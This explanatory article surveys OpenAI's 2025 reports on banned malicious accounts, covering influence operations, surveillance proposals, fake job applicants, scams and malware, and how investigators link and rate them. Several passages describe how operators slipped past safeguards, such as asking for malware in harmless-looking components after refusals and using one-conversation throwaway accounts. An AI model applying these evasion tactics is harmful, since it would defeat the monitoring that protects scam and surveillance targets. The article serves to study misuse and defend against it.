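# OpenAI's 2025 reports on malicious uses of its models

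## How OpenAI finds, bans and reports misuse

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes reports on accounts it has banned for deceiving, defrauding, spying on or attacking other people. Security researchers call the people and groups behind such accounts threat actors. OpenAI published three of these reports in 2025, on 21 February, 5 June and 7 October. They cover sales pitches for surveillance software, political propaganda under false names, romance and job frauds, and malware.

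The series had begun a year earlier, on 14 February 2024, with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). OpenAI had closed the accounts of five hacking groups, two affiliated with China and one each with Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that the leads came from Microsoft's analysts, who already tracked the groups' infrastructure and shared what they had with OpenAI. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five covert influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), published that October, counted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks disrupted since the start of the year.

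The first of the 2025 reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), has eight case studies. The June report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), has ten. The October report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), has seven case sections, some of which cover several networks; the one on scams covers operations from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI said it had by then disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. Announcing the October report, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", which is the main conclusion of the year's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) kept the 2025 format, while OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and OpenAI's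 *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) each covered two cases on a single theme.

Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang signed all three 2025 reports, with a changing group of colleagues. Nimmo, the best known of them, studied medieval languages and worked as a journalist in Eastern Europe, where he became interested in Russian influence activity. According to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), the transcript of a public conversation with him, he then co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, led investigations at Graphika, a social network analysis firm, and led threat intelligence at Meta. His unit at OpenAI consists of analysts, investigators and security engineers.

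### From a lead to a ban

OpenAI finds some leads for its investigations itself and gets others from outside. Its large-scale screening for hacking activity detected the developer of "ScopeCreep", a piece of Windows malware described in its June report. Meta tipped OpenAI off about a China-origin influence operation and, separately, a task scam in Cambodia. (A task scam offers good pay for trivial work, then demands payment before the victim can withdraw the "earnings".) An industry partner that OpenAI did not name supplied the tip for a North Korean hacking case. Another group of task scammers accidentally texted an OpenAI investigator in a bulk message to what looked like random British phone numbers.

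Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same operation. They link accounts through technical traces or shared behaviour, and a set of accounts linked this way is called an account cluster. In one October case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In another case, the same few dubious employers kept appearing in conversations across many accounts. Careful operators make their accounts harder to link. ScopeCreep's developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account.

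OpenAI usually infers an operation's country of origin from the language of the prompts and the hours of work. The people behind "Sponsored Discontent", who placed anti-American articles in Latin American news outlets, asked for text in Spanish and English but wrote their instructions in Chinese, mostly during mainland Chinese business hours. The language of the prompts is useful evidence because operators have less reason to disguise their instructions than their posts. Neither clue is proof, because Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines are in the same time zone as China, many people outside the mainland write Chinese, and a virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's location.

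Clues also stop working over time. In the OpenAI conversation, Nimmo recalled that for a few months around the end of 2023, investigators could find fake accounts by searching social media for the phrase "as an AI language model", until it became a joke that everyone was using. More recently, some operators have removed the long dashes that people associate with ChatGPT. Nimmo said that if they don't replace the dashes with other punctuation, the garbled sentences give them away instead.

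Investigators next search the open internet for matches to completions, which are the text, code or images that a model returns in response to a prompt. Latin American news sites often ran the "Sponsored Discontent" articles on the day ChatGPT produced them, which made them easy to match. An operator working for Iranian influence networks rewrote articles before publishing them, so OpenAI used its own models to compare the meaning of the two versions and concluded that one was very probably a rewrite of the other. OpenAI could not find any of the comments about dissidents generated by "Peer Review", a cluster promoting a Chinese surveillance tool.

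OpenAI bans the accounts and shares what it has learned. While asking ChatGPT to debug code, apparent North Korean hackers pasted web addresses where they kept malicious programs that security vendors did not yet know about. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several vendors now detect the programs. In the ScopeCreep case, OpenAI worked with the code-hosting provider to take down the repository that was spreading the malware.

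A ban blocks access to ChatGPT but doesn't remove an operation's social media accounts. The Philippine news site Philstar found part of one network still posting on X after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts. A Philippine marketing firm tried several times to get back onto ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls recidivist activity.

### How OpenAI writes up a case

Most case studies have four parts. "Actor" identifies the users as far as OpenAI can. "Behavior" describes how they worked, on ChatGPT and elsewhere. "Completions" describes what the model produced for them, and "impact" gives OpenAI's estimate of the activity's effects. The October sections on scams and on users linked to the Chinese government don't follow this format and instead group several cases by theme.

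Under "actor", the phrase "likely originated in China" describes a location and leaves open whether any government gave orders. In October OpenAI described a cluster of malware developers only as "Korean-language operators". Their activity overlapped with a campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea that the security firm Trellix had reported, and it fitted what researchers know of North Korean groups, but OpenAI wrote that it was "not able to independently make an attribution". OpenAI is similarly cautious about what users say about themselves. When one told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, OpenAI reported this as a claim it could not verify.

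Nimmo has given a good reason for the caution. The Russian operation "Stop News" follows Kremlin priorities closely, but its operators also used the same accounts to write advertisements for small Russian companies and unlicensed online gambling. That looks more like a marketing firm with several clients, one of whom pays for propaganda, than an operation run by the state.

Many of these users' requests would look harmless on their own. OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests, such as translation or debugging, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. The October report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who was refused when he asked for plainly malicious code, so he asked for components instead. One was code that monitors the clipboard, which is common in ordinary software but is also used in malware that replaces a copied cryptocurrency address with the thief's.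 A filter that judged each request separately would have to either help the thief or refuse honest programmers, so OpenAI judges patterns of behaviour. In this case, a few accounts returned to the same code across many conversations and also asked for help extracting browser passwords and sending files out through Telegram.

For hacking cases, the reports add a table that sorts the activity into LLM ATT&CK categories ("LLM" stands for large language model). MITRE ATT&CK is a standard catalogue of attack techniques. In February 2024, Microsoft proposed nine additions for attackers who use language models, including "LLM-informed reconnaissance", "LLM-supported social engineering" and "LLM-optimized payload crafting". ScopeCreep's developer, for example, wanted help with commands that would make Windows Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, ignore the malware. OpenAI filed this under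 "LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion". The labels describe what a user was trying to do, not how dangerous it was or whether it worked. OpenAI's tables also include categories that are not among Microsoft's nine, such as "LLM-assisted post-compromise activity".

### The Breakout Scale

Influence operations get a grade instead. The grading system is Nimmo's own. He devised it while at Graphika, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sets out six categories:

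1. The operation stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or through several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities.
4. It breaks out of social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

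The Breakout Scale rates influence operations by how far they spread. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that analysts can use it without measuring any change in how an operation's targets behave. This makes it quick to use, and other researchers can check a rating against public posts. OpenAI lowered "Stop News" from Category 3 to Category 2 after one such check, in which the French agency VIGINUM and others showed that the operation's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. High ratings are rare, and OpenAI did not disrupt its first Category 5 operation until October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

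*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale suits campaigns that seek virality but fits poorly when success means building relationships or settling into a community. A fake consultant who won the confidence of three officials would score near the bottom. OpenAI faced this problem in June with "VAGue Focus", an operation that approached people for information using invented firms as cover. OpenAI graded only the public posts and wrote that it lacked the evidence to assess the rest.

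### The Ghana election case

In November 2024, before Ghana's presidential election of 7 December, OpenAI disrupted an operation that supported the vice-president, Mahamudu Bawumia, and attacked his opponent, the former president John Mahama. OpenAI published the details in February 2025.

The operation centred on a website called "Empowering Ghana", which presented itself as a youth initiative. Its articles were all about Ghana, but its contact section listed a street address in Australia, a phone number that appeared to be invalid, and a link to a company that makes WordPress plugins. OpenAI linked the operation to DigitSol, a company with offices in the United Arab Emirates and Ghana, but did not give its evidence for that link or name a client.

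The operators had ChatGPT write articles for the website and many of Empowering Ghana's social media posts. They also had it write fake audience comments. For instance, they would request 30 short comments praising one of Bawumia's policies, and a single Instagram or X account would post all 30 in reply to an Empowering Ghana post.

Many of the Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, all supporting Bawumia. OpenAI knew from its own service that the operators regularly requested comments in batches of 30, and it sometimes found a whole batch under a single post. In those cases, at most two of the comments may have been written by real people. For the other posts, the same conclusion is an inference from the operators' habits, but a strong one because the totals are so consistently 30 or just above.

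Empowering Ghana's Instagram account had around 900,000 followers. Instagram's transparency settings indicated that 54% of them, or about 486,000 accounts, also followed one account about Australian legislation, which seems implausible for an audience interested in Ghanaian politics. OpenAI judged that someone had probably inflated the following, but said it could not confirm this from open sources. The overlap doesn't show whether the other 414,000 followers were real. Figures from other platforms suggest that there was little real interest. On 16 January 2025, Empowering Ghana had 1,535 followers on X and slightly more than 1,500 subscribers on YouTube, and its typical tweets drew engagements in the single or low double digits. OpenAI found no mainstream outlet that had amplified the material, and it rated the operation Category 2.

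### What OpenAI can and cannot see

Someone who saw only the Instagram page would have found a large following and steady, friendly comments. OpenAI could discount the comments because it had seen the order for them. An email provider or a social network usually handles one stage of an operation, but people use ChatGPT for several, from debugging code to drafting posts. Some of the operators also used it to write their own performance reviews. When ScopeCreep's developer pasted error messages into the chat, OpenAI could see information about the servers that controlled the malware.

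OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service. "Peer Review" used ChatGPT to debug code for its surveillance tool, but the code called on a model from Meta that anyone can download and run, and OpenAI could not tell whether, where or how anyone had deployed the tool. Operators also move between AI companies. Nimmo described one operation whose social media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks after OpenAI banned it, then resumed with text from another source. OpenAI connected the new text to a rival's model only when Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published a report on the same operation months later.

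OpenAI also struggles to tell whether scams make money. Conversations in the February romance scam mentioned individual transactions worth thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone had paid. A year later, the company wrote that its main evidence of another scam's impact was "the scammers' own inputs", which it could not verify either (OpenAI, February 2026).

The reports include sample posts, some website addresses and lists of headlines, but no full transcripts. OpenAI usually does not give the number of accounts it banned, though it reported five in the February case on Iran and "dozens" in a fake-employment scheme. Outsiders can therefore check follower counts and public posts, but they have to take OpenAI's word for what users asked ChatGPT to do and how OpenAI linked their accounts. The reports cover only operations that OpenAI detected and chose to write about, so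 they cannot show how common such misuse is.

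## Surveillance proposals and covert influence operations

### Tools for monitoring protest

The users behind "Peer Review", the surveillance cluster in OpenAI's February report, wanted ChatGPT to help them sell a tool they called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to their sales copy, it collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and picked out conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the tool's findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify any of this.

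Someone in the cluster had code that referred to Meta models, most often Llama 3.1 8B. Because that model runs on a user's own hardware, Meta would have been no better able than OpenAI to see the tool operating. OpenAI saw no sign of the tool running on its own models, but it did see people doing related work by hand. They uploaded screenshots of English-language documents and asked for translations and analysis. The documents included announcements of protests in Western cities for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

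Metz (2025), in *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool*, reported that OpenAI had evidence that a Chinese security operation "had built" the tool. That claim goes further than the published evidence, which consists of sales copy and code that someone was still debugging. Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate how complete a product is and who is using it.

In The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025), Meta replied that if the users had Llama, it was probably one of many models available to them, including Chinese ones, so limiting access to Western technology might not matter much. The user with the code also mentioned models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, which gives the reply some support. But both American companies had something at stake. OpenAI kept its models closed and was warning US politicians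 about Chinese AI, while critics accused Meta of helping Chinese developers by giving its models away.

In October OpenAI described two more proposals. One user, who connected through a VPN and may have been in China, asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. It would scan six platforms for what the user called extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. A second user, likely connected to a government entity, according to OpenAI, wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". This system would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when "high-risk" Uyghur-related people travelled. The user didn't define "high-risk".

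Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and the second did not ask for help building anything. Their requests are evidence that someone wanted to propose such systems. "Peer Review" went further because there was code, but OpenAI did not see a system in use in any of the three cases. ChatGPT gave fairly ordinary writing help with the Uyghur proposal, and matching bookings against police records is a database task that doesn't need a language model.

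Other users tried to investigate particular people. One asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question. OpenAI thought all this activity looked like individuals using ChatGPT on their own rather than an institution adopting it.

For *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals*, Lyngaas and Sciutto asked the Chinese embassy in Washington about the findings. Its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, replied, "We oppose groundless attacks and slanders against China", and praised China's rules for AI. The quoted statement does not address either proposal. Nimmo told the reporters that Chinese surveillance long predates these tools and that officials now hope AI will make them "a little bit better" at it. The reporters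 also asked OpenAI whether it knew of American military or intelligence agencies using ChatGPT for hacking. The company did not answer directly and referred them to its policy of using AI in support of democracy. All the government surveillance cases in the 2025 reports concern China, so they give no basis for comparing China with other states.

### "Sponsored Discontent"

The "Sponsored Discontent" accounts did two kinds of work. In the first, they wrote short comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School. X accounts posing as Americans and Indians posted the comments, which drew very little response. This was typical of Spamouflage, a long-running China-origin influence operation known for posting in large volumes and getting little engagement. OpenAI wrote that it might have attributed the case to Spamouflage if it had seen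 only this activity.

The other kind was new to OpenAI's investigators. The users asked ChatGPT to translate publicly available Chinese articles into Spanish and expand them, most often in the run-up to the 2024 summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Peru. OpenAI lists 19 articles that it matched to ChatGPT's output: 14 on Peruvian sites, two each in Mexico and Ecuador, and one in Spain. Six ran in *La República* in Peru. The articles covered subjects including homelessness, fentanyl, a strike by hotel workers and Donald Trump's tariffs, and criticised both main American parties.

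The operators probably paid to place at least some of these articles. The Peruvian site Wapa labelled one article "patrocinado" (sponsored), and the users had ChatGPT translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. Almost all the sites credited the same person, and some bylines linked that person to Jilin Yousen Culture Communication, which OpenAI believes is a Chinese company.

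OpenAI rated the operation Category 4, for breaking out into mainstream media, because the sites have many readers, though it could not measure how many people read the articles. The rating looks a little high, because a newspaper that sells space hasn't judged the content worth reporting, and a sponsored label may put readers off. Still, the articles could have reached people who would never have come across an obscure X account.

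### "Sneer Review"

The operators of "Sneer Review" faked replies to their own posts. Usually a "main" account, often new, posted on TikTok or X, and a series of other accounts replied. The operators used ChatGPT to write the comments, mostly in English and Chinese, with a few in Urdu. The accounts were carelessly disguised; for example, one with a Korean name commented in Urdu.

One target was "Reversed Front", a Taiwanese video and board game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The users generated dozens of hostile comments about it in Chinese, then a long article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash, at least part of which they had created themselves. Someone posted the article on an online forum.

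Another target was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan province. A TikTok account and a Facebook page posted a video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI found that the users had generated 220 comments for this campaign, and the TikTok video displayed 199. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT had probably written most of the visible comments. The totals do not prove that all 199 were fake, because at least 21 of the generated comments did not appear under the video and others may have been posted elsewhere or not at all.

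The users also had ChatGPT write a performance review of the operation. It covered timelines, target platforms and account maintenance, including logging in to each account and checking that it was active. OpenAI found that the review closely matched the accounts' public activity. This makes it unusually good evidence of how the work was organised, because a matching trail of posts is harder to invent than a claim in a review. A second document was an essay on how members of China's public security organisations should cultivate self-discipline. It suggests official work of some kind, but it concerns the police, while the one user who named an employer claimed to work for the Propaganda Department.

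Two TikTok videos received a combined 25,000 likes, and tweets from the main X account typically had about 10,000 views. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3, assuming those figures were real, and said it would lower the rating if more evidence showed they were not. The figures are open to doubt because most of the comments came from the operators, and a related video on Facebook had over 1,000 likes but no comments.

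### "VAGue Focus"

The people behind "VAGue Focus" seem to have wanted information more than attention. They posed as staff of three organisations, "Focus Lens News", "BrightWave Media Europe" and "Visionary Advisory Group". In material they gave ChatGPT, they described these organisations as fronts for collecting intelligence. On X, they posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts.

The operators had ChatGPT translate instructions from Chinese into English. According to the instructions, Visionary Advisory Group was looking for information on US economic and financial policy and would pay $2,000 an hour for an interview. The operators also used ChatGPT to translate offers to buy classified documents and to polish a letter to a US senator about a nomination. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the offers or the letter, but it found some of the operation's other messages on X,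 posted as public replies to journalists and researchers. The operators' later requests to ChatGPT suggest that few of their targets answered.

The operators described themselves as a large, technically advanced outfit that used machine learning to find influential people and ran fake social media campaigns. OpenAI found nine X accounts and one website. The Focus Lens News account had 17,000 followers, but it was created in 2014 under another name, tweeted for three days and then went silent until mid-2024, which is typical of a hijacked account. The consultancy's website gave an address in Turkey, but a menu in its English version still had the Chinese for "contact us". The characters were traditional, as used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, so they are weak evidence that the operation came from the mainland. OpenAI's attribution to China rests more on the Chinese prompts and the working hours.

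### Smaller campaigns

OpenAI connected the operation "High Five" to Comm&Sense, a Philippine marketing company. The operators used ChatGPT to analyse posts about Philippine politics, suggest themes for replies, and write comments of up to ten words that praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or mocked Vice-President Sara Duterte. Comm&Sense had not responded to the Inquirer's request for comment when the newspaper published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*.

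"Uncle Spam", a China-origin operation, argued both for and against American tariffs. Its operators also created fake personas of US veterans critical of the Trump administration, with a "Veterans for Justice" logo made by ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT for code to collect user profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky. Most of their posts on X got few or no likes.

The "Helgoland Bite" accounts, apparently in Russia, wrote in German about Germany's 2025 election and supported the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. The operation's Telegram channel posed as local independent news and had 1,755 subscribers. A website in the Moscow-linked Pravda network regularly reposted the channel's posts word for word. The operation also had an X account with over 27,000 followers.

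In February, OpenAI reported that one of the five Iranian accounts it had banned had written for both the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) and STORM-2035, which analysts had treated as separate operations. This suggests that the two operations shared a worker, but it doesn't show that one organisation ran both. The Iranian users more often wanted help designing English and Spanish lessons.

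By June, STORM-2035 had returned to ChatGPT. Its operators prompted it in Persian for about a dozen tweets at a time, on subjects such as Scottish independence and Latino rights, and posted them from accounts posing as residents of the US, UK, Ireland and Venezuela. One account that usually wrote about Scotland in English slipped into Spanish.

OpenAI named the operation "Nine—emdash Line" after the long dashes in its posts and China's "nine-dash line" claim in the South China Sea. The operators accused Vietnam of damaging the environment there, President Marcos of using drugs, and Hong Kong democracy activists of being criminals or traitors. OpenAI later found overlapping content in another operation from China, but not enough overlap to establish a connection.

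### "Stop News" and the French correction

When OpenAI first banned the Russian operation "Stop News" in 2024, its operators relied heavily on AI-generated pictures. After they came back, they made fewer pictures and more videos. They generated a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT for a video prompt for each piece, apparently to use with another company's model. ChatGPT then translated the script into French. OpenAI could not tell which model had made the videos. A caption in one of them contains a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so someone had probably transcribed the soundtrack without a French speaker checking it.

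The operation's main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and the 56 videos on its TikTok channel averaged 105 likes. OpenAI had originally rated the operation Category 3, largely because of its supposed partnerships with British websites. If they had been real, outside publishers would have agreed to carry the operation's material, and it would have reached their readers.

VIGINUM, the French agency that counters foreign digital interference, investigated the same activity and published its findings on 12 June 2025 in a joint report with the British Foreign Office and the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *African initiative*, 2025). VIGINUM and other researchers found that the operators had exploited technical flaws in the British websites to add material without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI had mistaken the material's presence on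 those sites for a sign that other people had accepted it. Without the partnerships, the operation falls in Category 2, because it was active on several platforms but had no significant audience outside its own accounts.

AFP's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* reports that VIGINUM thought a web marketing company probably ran the fake news sites as a subcontractor of African Initiative, a Moscow news agency whose activities the Russian state likely directs. This supports OpenAI's impression of a marketing firm with several clients, and makes African Initiative the probable client for the propaganda. The sites carried several thousand articles, mostly on harmless subjects such as cinema and sport, apparently to persuade other media to link to them. African Initiative did not immediately respond to AFP.

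### The ratings compared

OpenAI rated eleven influence operations in the 2025 reports, including the Ghana election case.

| Operation | Report | Apparent origin | Category | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035's return | June | Iran | 1 | X only; typically 150–350 views and no likes |
| IUVM and STORM-2035 | February | Iran | 2 (low end) | 157 followers on one of the main X accounts |
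| Ghana election | February | Company with offices in the UAE and Ghana | 2 | Mostly fake comments; followers probably inflated |
| "High Five" | June | Philippines | 2 | Thousands of comments, most with no response |
| "VAGue Focus" | June | China | 2 (low end; public posts only) | 17,000 followers on an account that was probably hijacked |
| "Uncle Spam" | June | China | 2 | Few or no likes on most posts |
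| "Helgoland Bite" | June | Russia | 2 (upper end) | Over 27,000 followers on X; reposts by a Pravda site |
| "Stop News" | October | Russia | 2 (previously 3) | 172 followers on X; about 1,900 each on YouTube and TikTok |
| "Nine—emdash Line" | October | China | 2 | Replies and reposts often only from its own accounts |
| "Sneer Review" | June | China | 3 (low end, if engagement was real) | 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos |
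| "Sponsored Discontent" | February | China | 4 | Articles on widely read news sites; readership unknown |

A higher category does not always mean a larger audience. The Iranian operators dropped from Category 2 in February to Category 1 in June, but their tweets attracted almost no response in either period. The main difference was that their material appeared on both websites and X in February, but only on X in June. Category 2 also includes both an operation whose X account had 157 followers and one whose account had over 27,000. For low-rated operations, the follower and engagement figures are therefore more informative than the category.

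## Fake job applicants, scams and malware

### Jobs under false names

Many of the people whose accounts OpenAI banned in 2025 wanted money and had no political aims. In February, OpenAI reported that it had banned dozens of accounts over a scheme to get remote jobs under false names.

The operators first invented an applicant and had ChatGPT write a résumé, an online profile and a cover letter, often tailored to a particular job advertisement. They also invented people to give references and recommend the applicant for openings. They appear to have used ChatGPT to answer employers' questions during interviews, though OpenAI did not see them use its speech tools.

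Companies often send laptops to remote hires, and a laptop that connects from the wrong country exposes the worker. The operators therefore wrote social media posts to recruit people who would keep the laptop at home while someone elsewhere controlled it. They also looked for people willing to lend their identities so that applicants could pass background checks. One post seemed designed to recruit Americans who would not know what they were supporting.

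Some of the operators then used ChatGPT to do the work, including writing code, fixing faults and messaging coworkers. They also asked it for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls, worked odd hours or logged in from countries they weren't supposed to be in. These requests are the best evidence that some applicants were hired, because only someone with a job would have coworkers to message. OpenAI did not name any employers or say how many jobs the operators got.

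In February, the operators were creating each persona by hand. By June, OpenAI was seeing scripts that produced résumés in a loop, matching each one to a job description and giving it a consistent work history, education and references. The operators had also asked about building software to track their applications.

The accounts in the June report seemed to belong to two kinds of people. Core operators ran the automation, wrote what looked like advertisements for contractors, and researched how to get past live-video identity checks. The likely contractors filled in applications and wrote to the core operators about their pay and the personas they were to use. There were signs that people in Africa were posing as applicants, while the core operators tried to recruit people in North America to run the laptops.

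OpenAI wrote in both reports that it "cannot determine the locations or nationalities" of the people involved. Their behaviour matched schemes that other companies and US prosecutors had connected to North Korea, in which workers take jobs at Western companies under false identities and the regime collects the income. Nationality is a less useful clue when the schemes use contractors, since a contractor in Africa or the United States could be working for North Korea without knowing it.

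OpenAI could not tell how well the June campaigns had worked. It pointed out that using ChatGPT at every step made the operators more efficient, but also let OpenAI see every step and share what it learned with other companies and the authorities.

### Task scams

The operators of "Wrong Number", a scam in OpenAI's June report, accidentally texted an OpenAI investigator. They were probably in Cambodia and used ChatGPT mainly to translate incoming messages into Chinese and their replies into English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German or Haitian Creole. OpenAI used the case to introduce a simple description of how such frauds work: the "ping", the "zing" and the "sting".

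The ping is the first contact with a stranger. "Wrong Number" sent text messages offering high pay for trivial work, such as liking social media posts. One message offered more than $5 per TikTok like. OpenAI found sellers on online marketplaces charging less than $10 for 1,000 likes, or under one cent each, so the offer was over 500 times the market price. People who replied were sent to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram.

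The zing creates enthusiasm or, in other scams, panic. The operators talked about bonuses, showed people how much they had "earned" and sometimes made a small payment to build trust. They encouraged people to recruit others and even suggested hosting dinners. In at least one case, a user asked ChatGPT to write a conversation in which several invented workers discussed their earnings.

In the sting, the scammers demanded a deposit of up to several hundred dollars, a "handling fee", or a supposedly refundable cryptocurrency payment to a "merchant". In one Telegram message, they told the recipient to buy £20 of cryptocurrency and send it to an unnamed merchant.

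ChatGPT does not seem to have written the first WhatsApp and Telegram messages. They were stock text that would fit any conversation, so a model was of little use until the target replied in a language the scammer couldn't read.

Some people evidently paid, because OpenAI saw "employees" demanding refunds. It also found users it considered genuine defending the companies on social media. Both observations fit public reports that some of these companies charged new recruits large joining fees and used part of the money to pay existing workers just enough to keep them interested.

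The scammers behind the task scam in the February report worked mostly between Urdu and English. A "recruiter" advertised remote work at, for example, $300 a day for a few hours. A "mentor" then took over, claiming to represent a luxury brand whose website the scammers had imitated. The job was to submit 25 to 35 five-star reviews a day through a "training account", where the worker's supposed earnings rose quickly.

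The worker had to pay an "activation fee" to withdraw the money. The mentor suggested borrowing it from friends or family if necessary, and became aggressive if the worker refused. Anyone who paid got another excuse, often with a further fee. OpenAI thought few targets went that far, and based its view partly on mentors' repeated requests to ChatGPT for messages to people who had stopped replying.

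### Romance and investment scams

In a romance-baiting scam, also called "pig butchering", the scammer builds a false relationship with the victim and steers them into a fake investment. The operators in OpenAI's February case, again probably in Cambodia, looked for men who seemed to be over 40, often doctors or others in medicine, and replied to their social media posts. They favored posts about golf, some of them months or years old. Their accounts used pictures of young women, at least some of which they had copied from real models or influencers.

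Within days, the "woman" suggested moving to a more private messaging app. Her messages became affectionate, and then she mentioned that she had made a lot of money by following the advice of a relative in finance. She offered to show the man how to do the same. Once he had put money into a trading app, he got an excuse every time he tried to withdraw his "profits".

The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate these chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. Sometimes they gave it the woman's biography, including her job and hobbies, and asked for a reply in the voice of a flirtatious young woman. Some targets recognised the scam and said so.

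October's report described more elaborate scams. One Cambodian operation invited people to WhatsApp groups whose names resembled that of a legitimate investment firm. Newcomers saw about half a dozen people discussing investments, one presented as an "expert" and the others as investors with varying experience and confidence. The scammers had written all the parts and had ChatGPT translate the whole conversation from Chinese at once. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages blaming the ban on false reports by a competitor.

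Another operation in Cambodia had ChatGPT invent detailed biographies for investment experts and then continue conversations with targets as those experts. Scammers very likely based in Nigeria asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media advertising. They also asked it to check whether their advertisements complied with a platform's terms of service.

Staff at a scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules, write internal announcements, manage accounts, and assign desks and dormitory places. Some asked about the penalties for running online scams. These requests suggest a workplace with many employees who lived on site, but they reveal little about how the fraud worked.

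People who work in scam compounds may themselves be victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a network that was probably in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city known for such compounds. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated police to collect fake fines. It also advertised "chatter" jobs with flights and accommodation included, and kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI thought, based on the scammers' own messages, that the network might have contacted hundreds of targets, but it could not verify the losses described in those messages.

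Another Cambodian network, described in the February 2026 report, posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. OpenAI called its combination of hand-written prompts and an automated chatbot unusual. In the 2025 cases, the scammers usually took part in the conversations themselves and used ChatGPT to help them write.

### The three-to-one estimate

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT protects people from scams. In its October report, it estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than others use it to commit them. OpenAI did not explain how it made this estimate, and it has described the comparison differently elsewhere.

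OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter from late September 2025, attributes the estimate to Jack Stubbs, a company investigator. The newsletter compares the number of people protecting themselves with the number of attempts by scammers. *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025), an account of a talk Stubbs gave a week later, compares "scam-detection interactions" with attempts at misuse. Scripps News then reported the ratio as three to one, omitting "up to".

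These differences matter because one romance scam can take hundreds of messages, while checking a suspicious text may take only one. The newsletter gives one absolute figure, about 15 million "scam check" messages a month. If the ratio also counted messages, it would imply at least 5 million scam messages a month on ChatGPT. OpenAI published no such figure, so readers can't tell whether the ratio counts messages.

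Scammers are also harder to identify than people who ask whether a text is a scam, because a request to translate a love letter, for example, doesn't reveal its purpose. Any scammers that OpenAI misses would make the ratio look better than it is.

Even an accurate ratio would not show how much money ChatGPT saved people, because some check a message after they have paid and some of the messages they check are genuine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had helped people correctly identify every scam operation in the October report, but it didn't say how often the model gave wrong answers. The 15 million messages are good evidence that many people want this kind of help. The three-to-one figure is better treated as a rough estimate by an investigator whose company benefits from it.

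### Hackers with different levels of skill

The hacking accounts in OpenAI's February report may have belonged to two North Korean groups, which the security industry calls Velvet Chollima and Stardust Chollima. Their users asked for help with tools for breaking into computers remotely and with phishing, which uses messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware. Some of the phishing targeted cryptocurrency investors. OpenAI considered this mixture of hacking and interest in cryptocurrency typical of North Korean groups. ChatGPT refused some of the requests. Security vendors learned to detect some of the hackers' own programs, which was the clearest result of the case.

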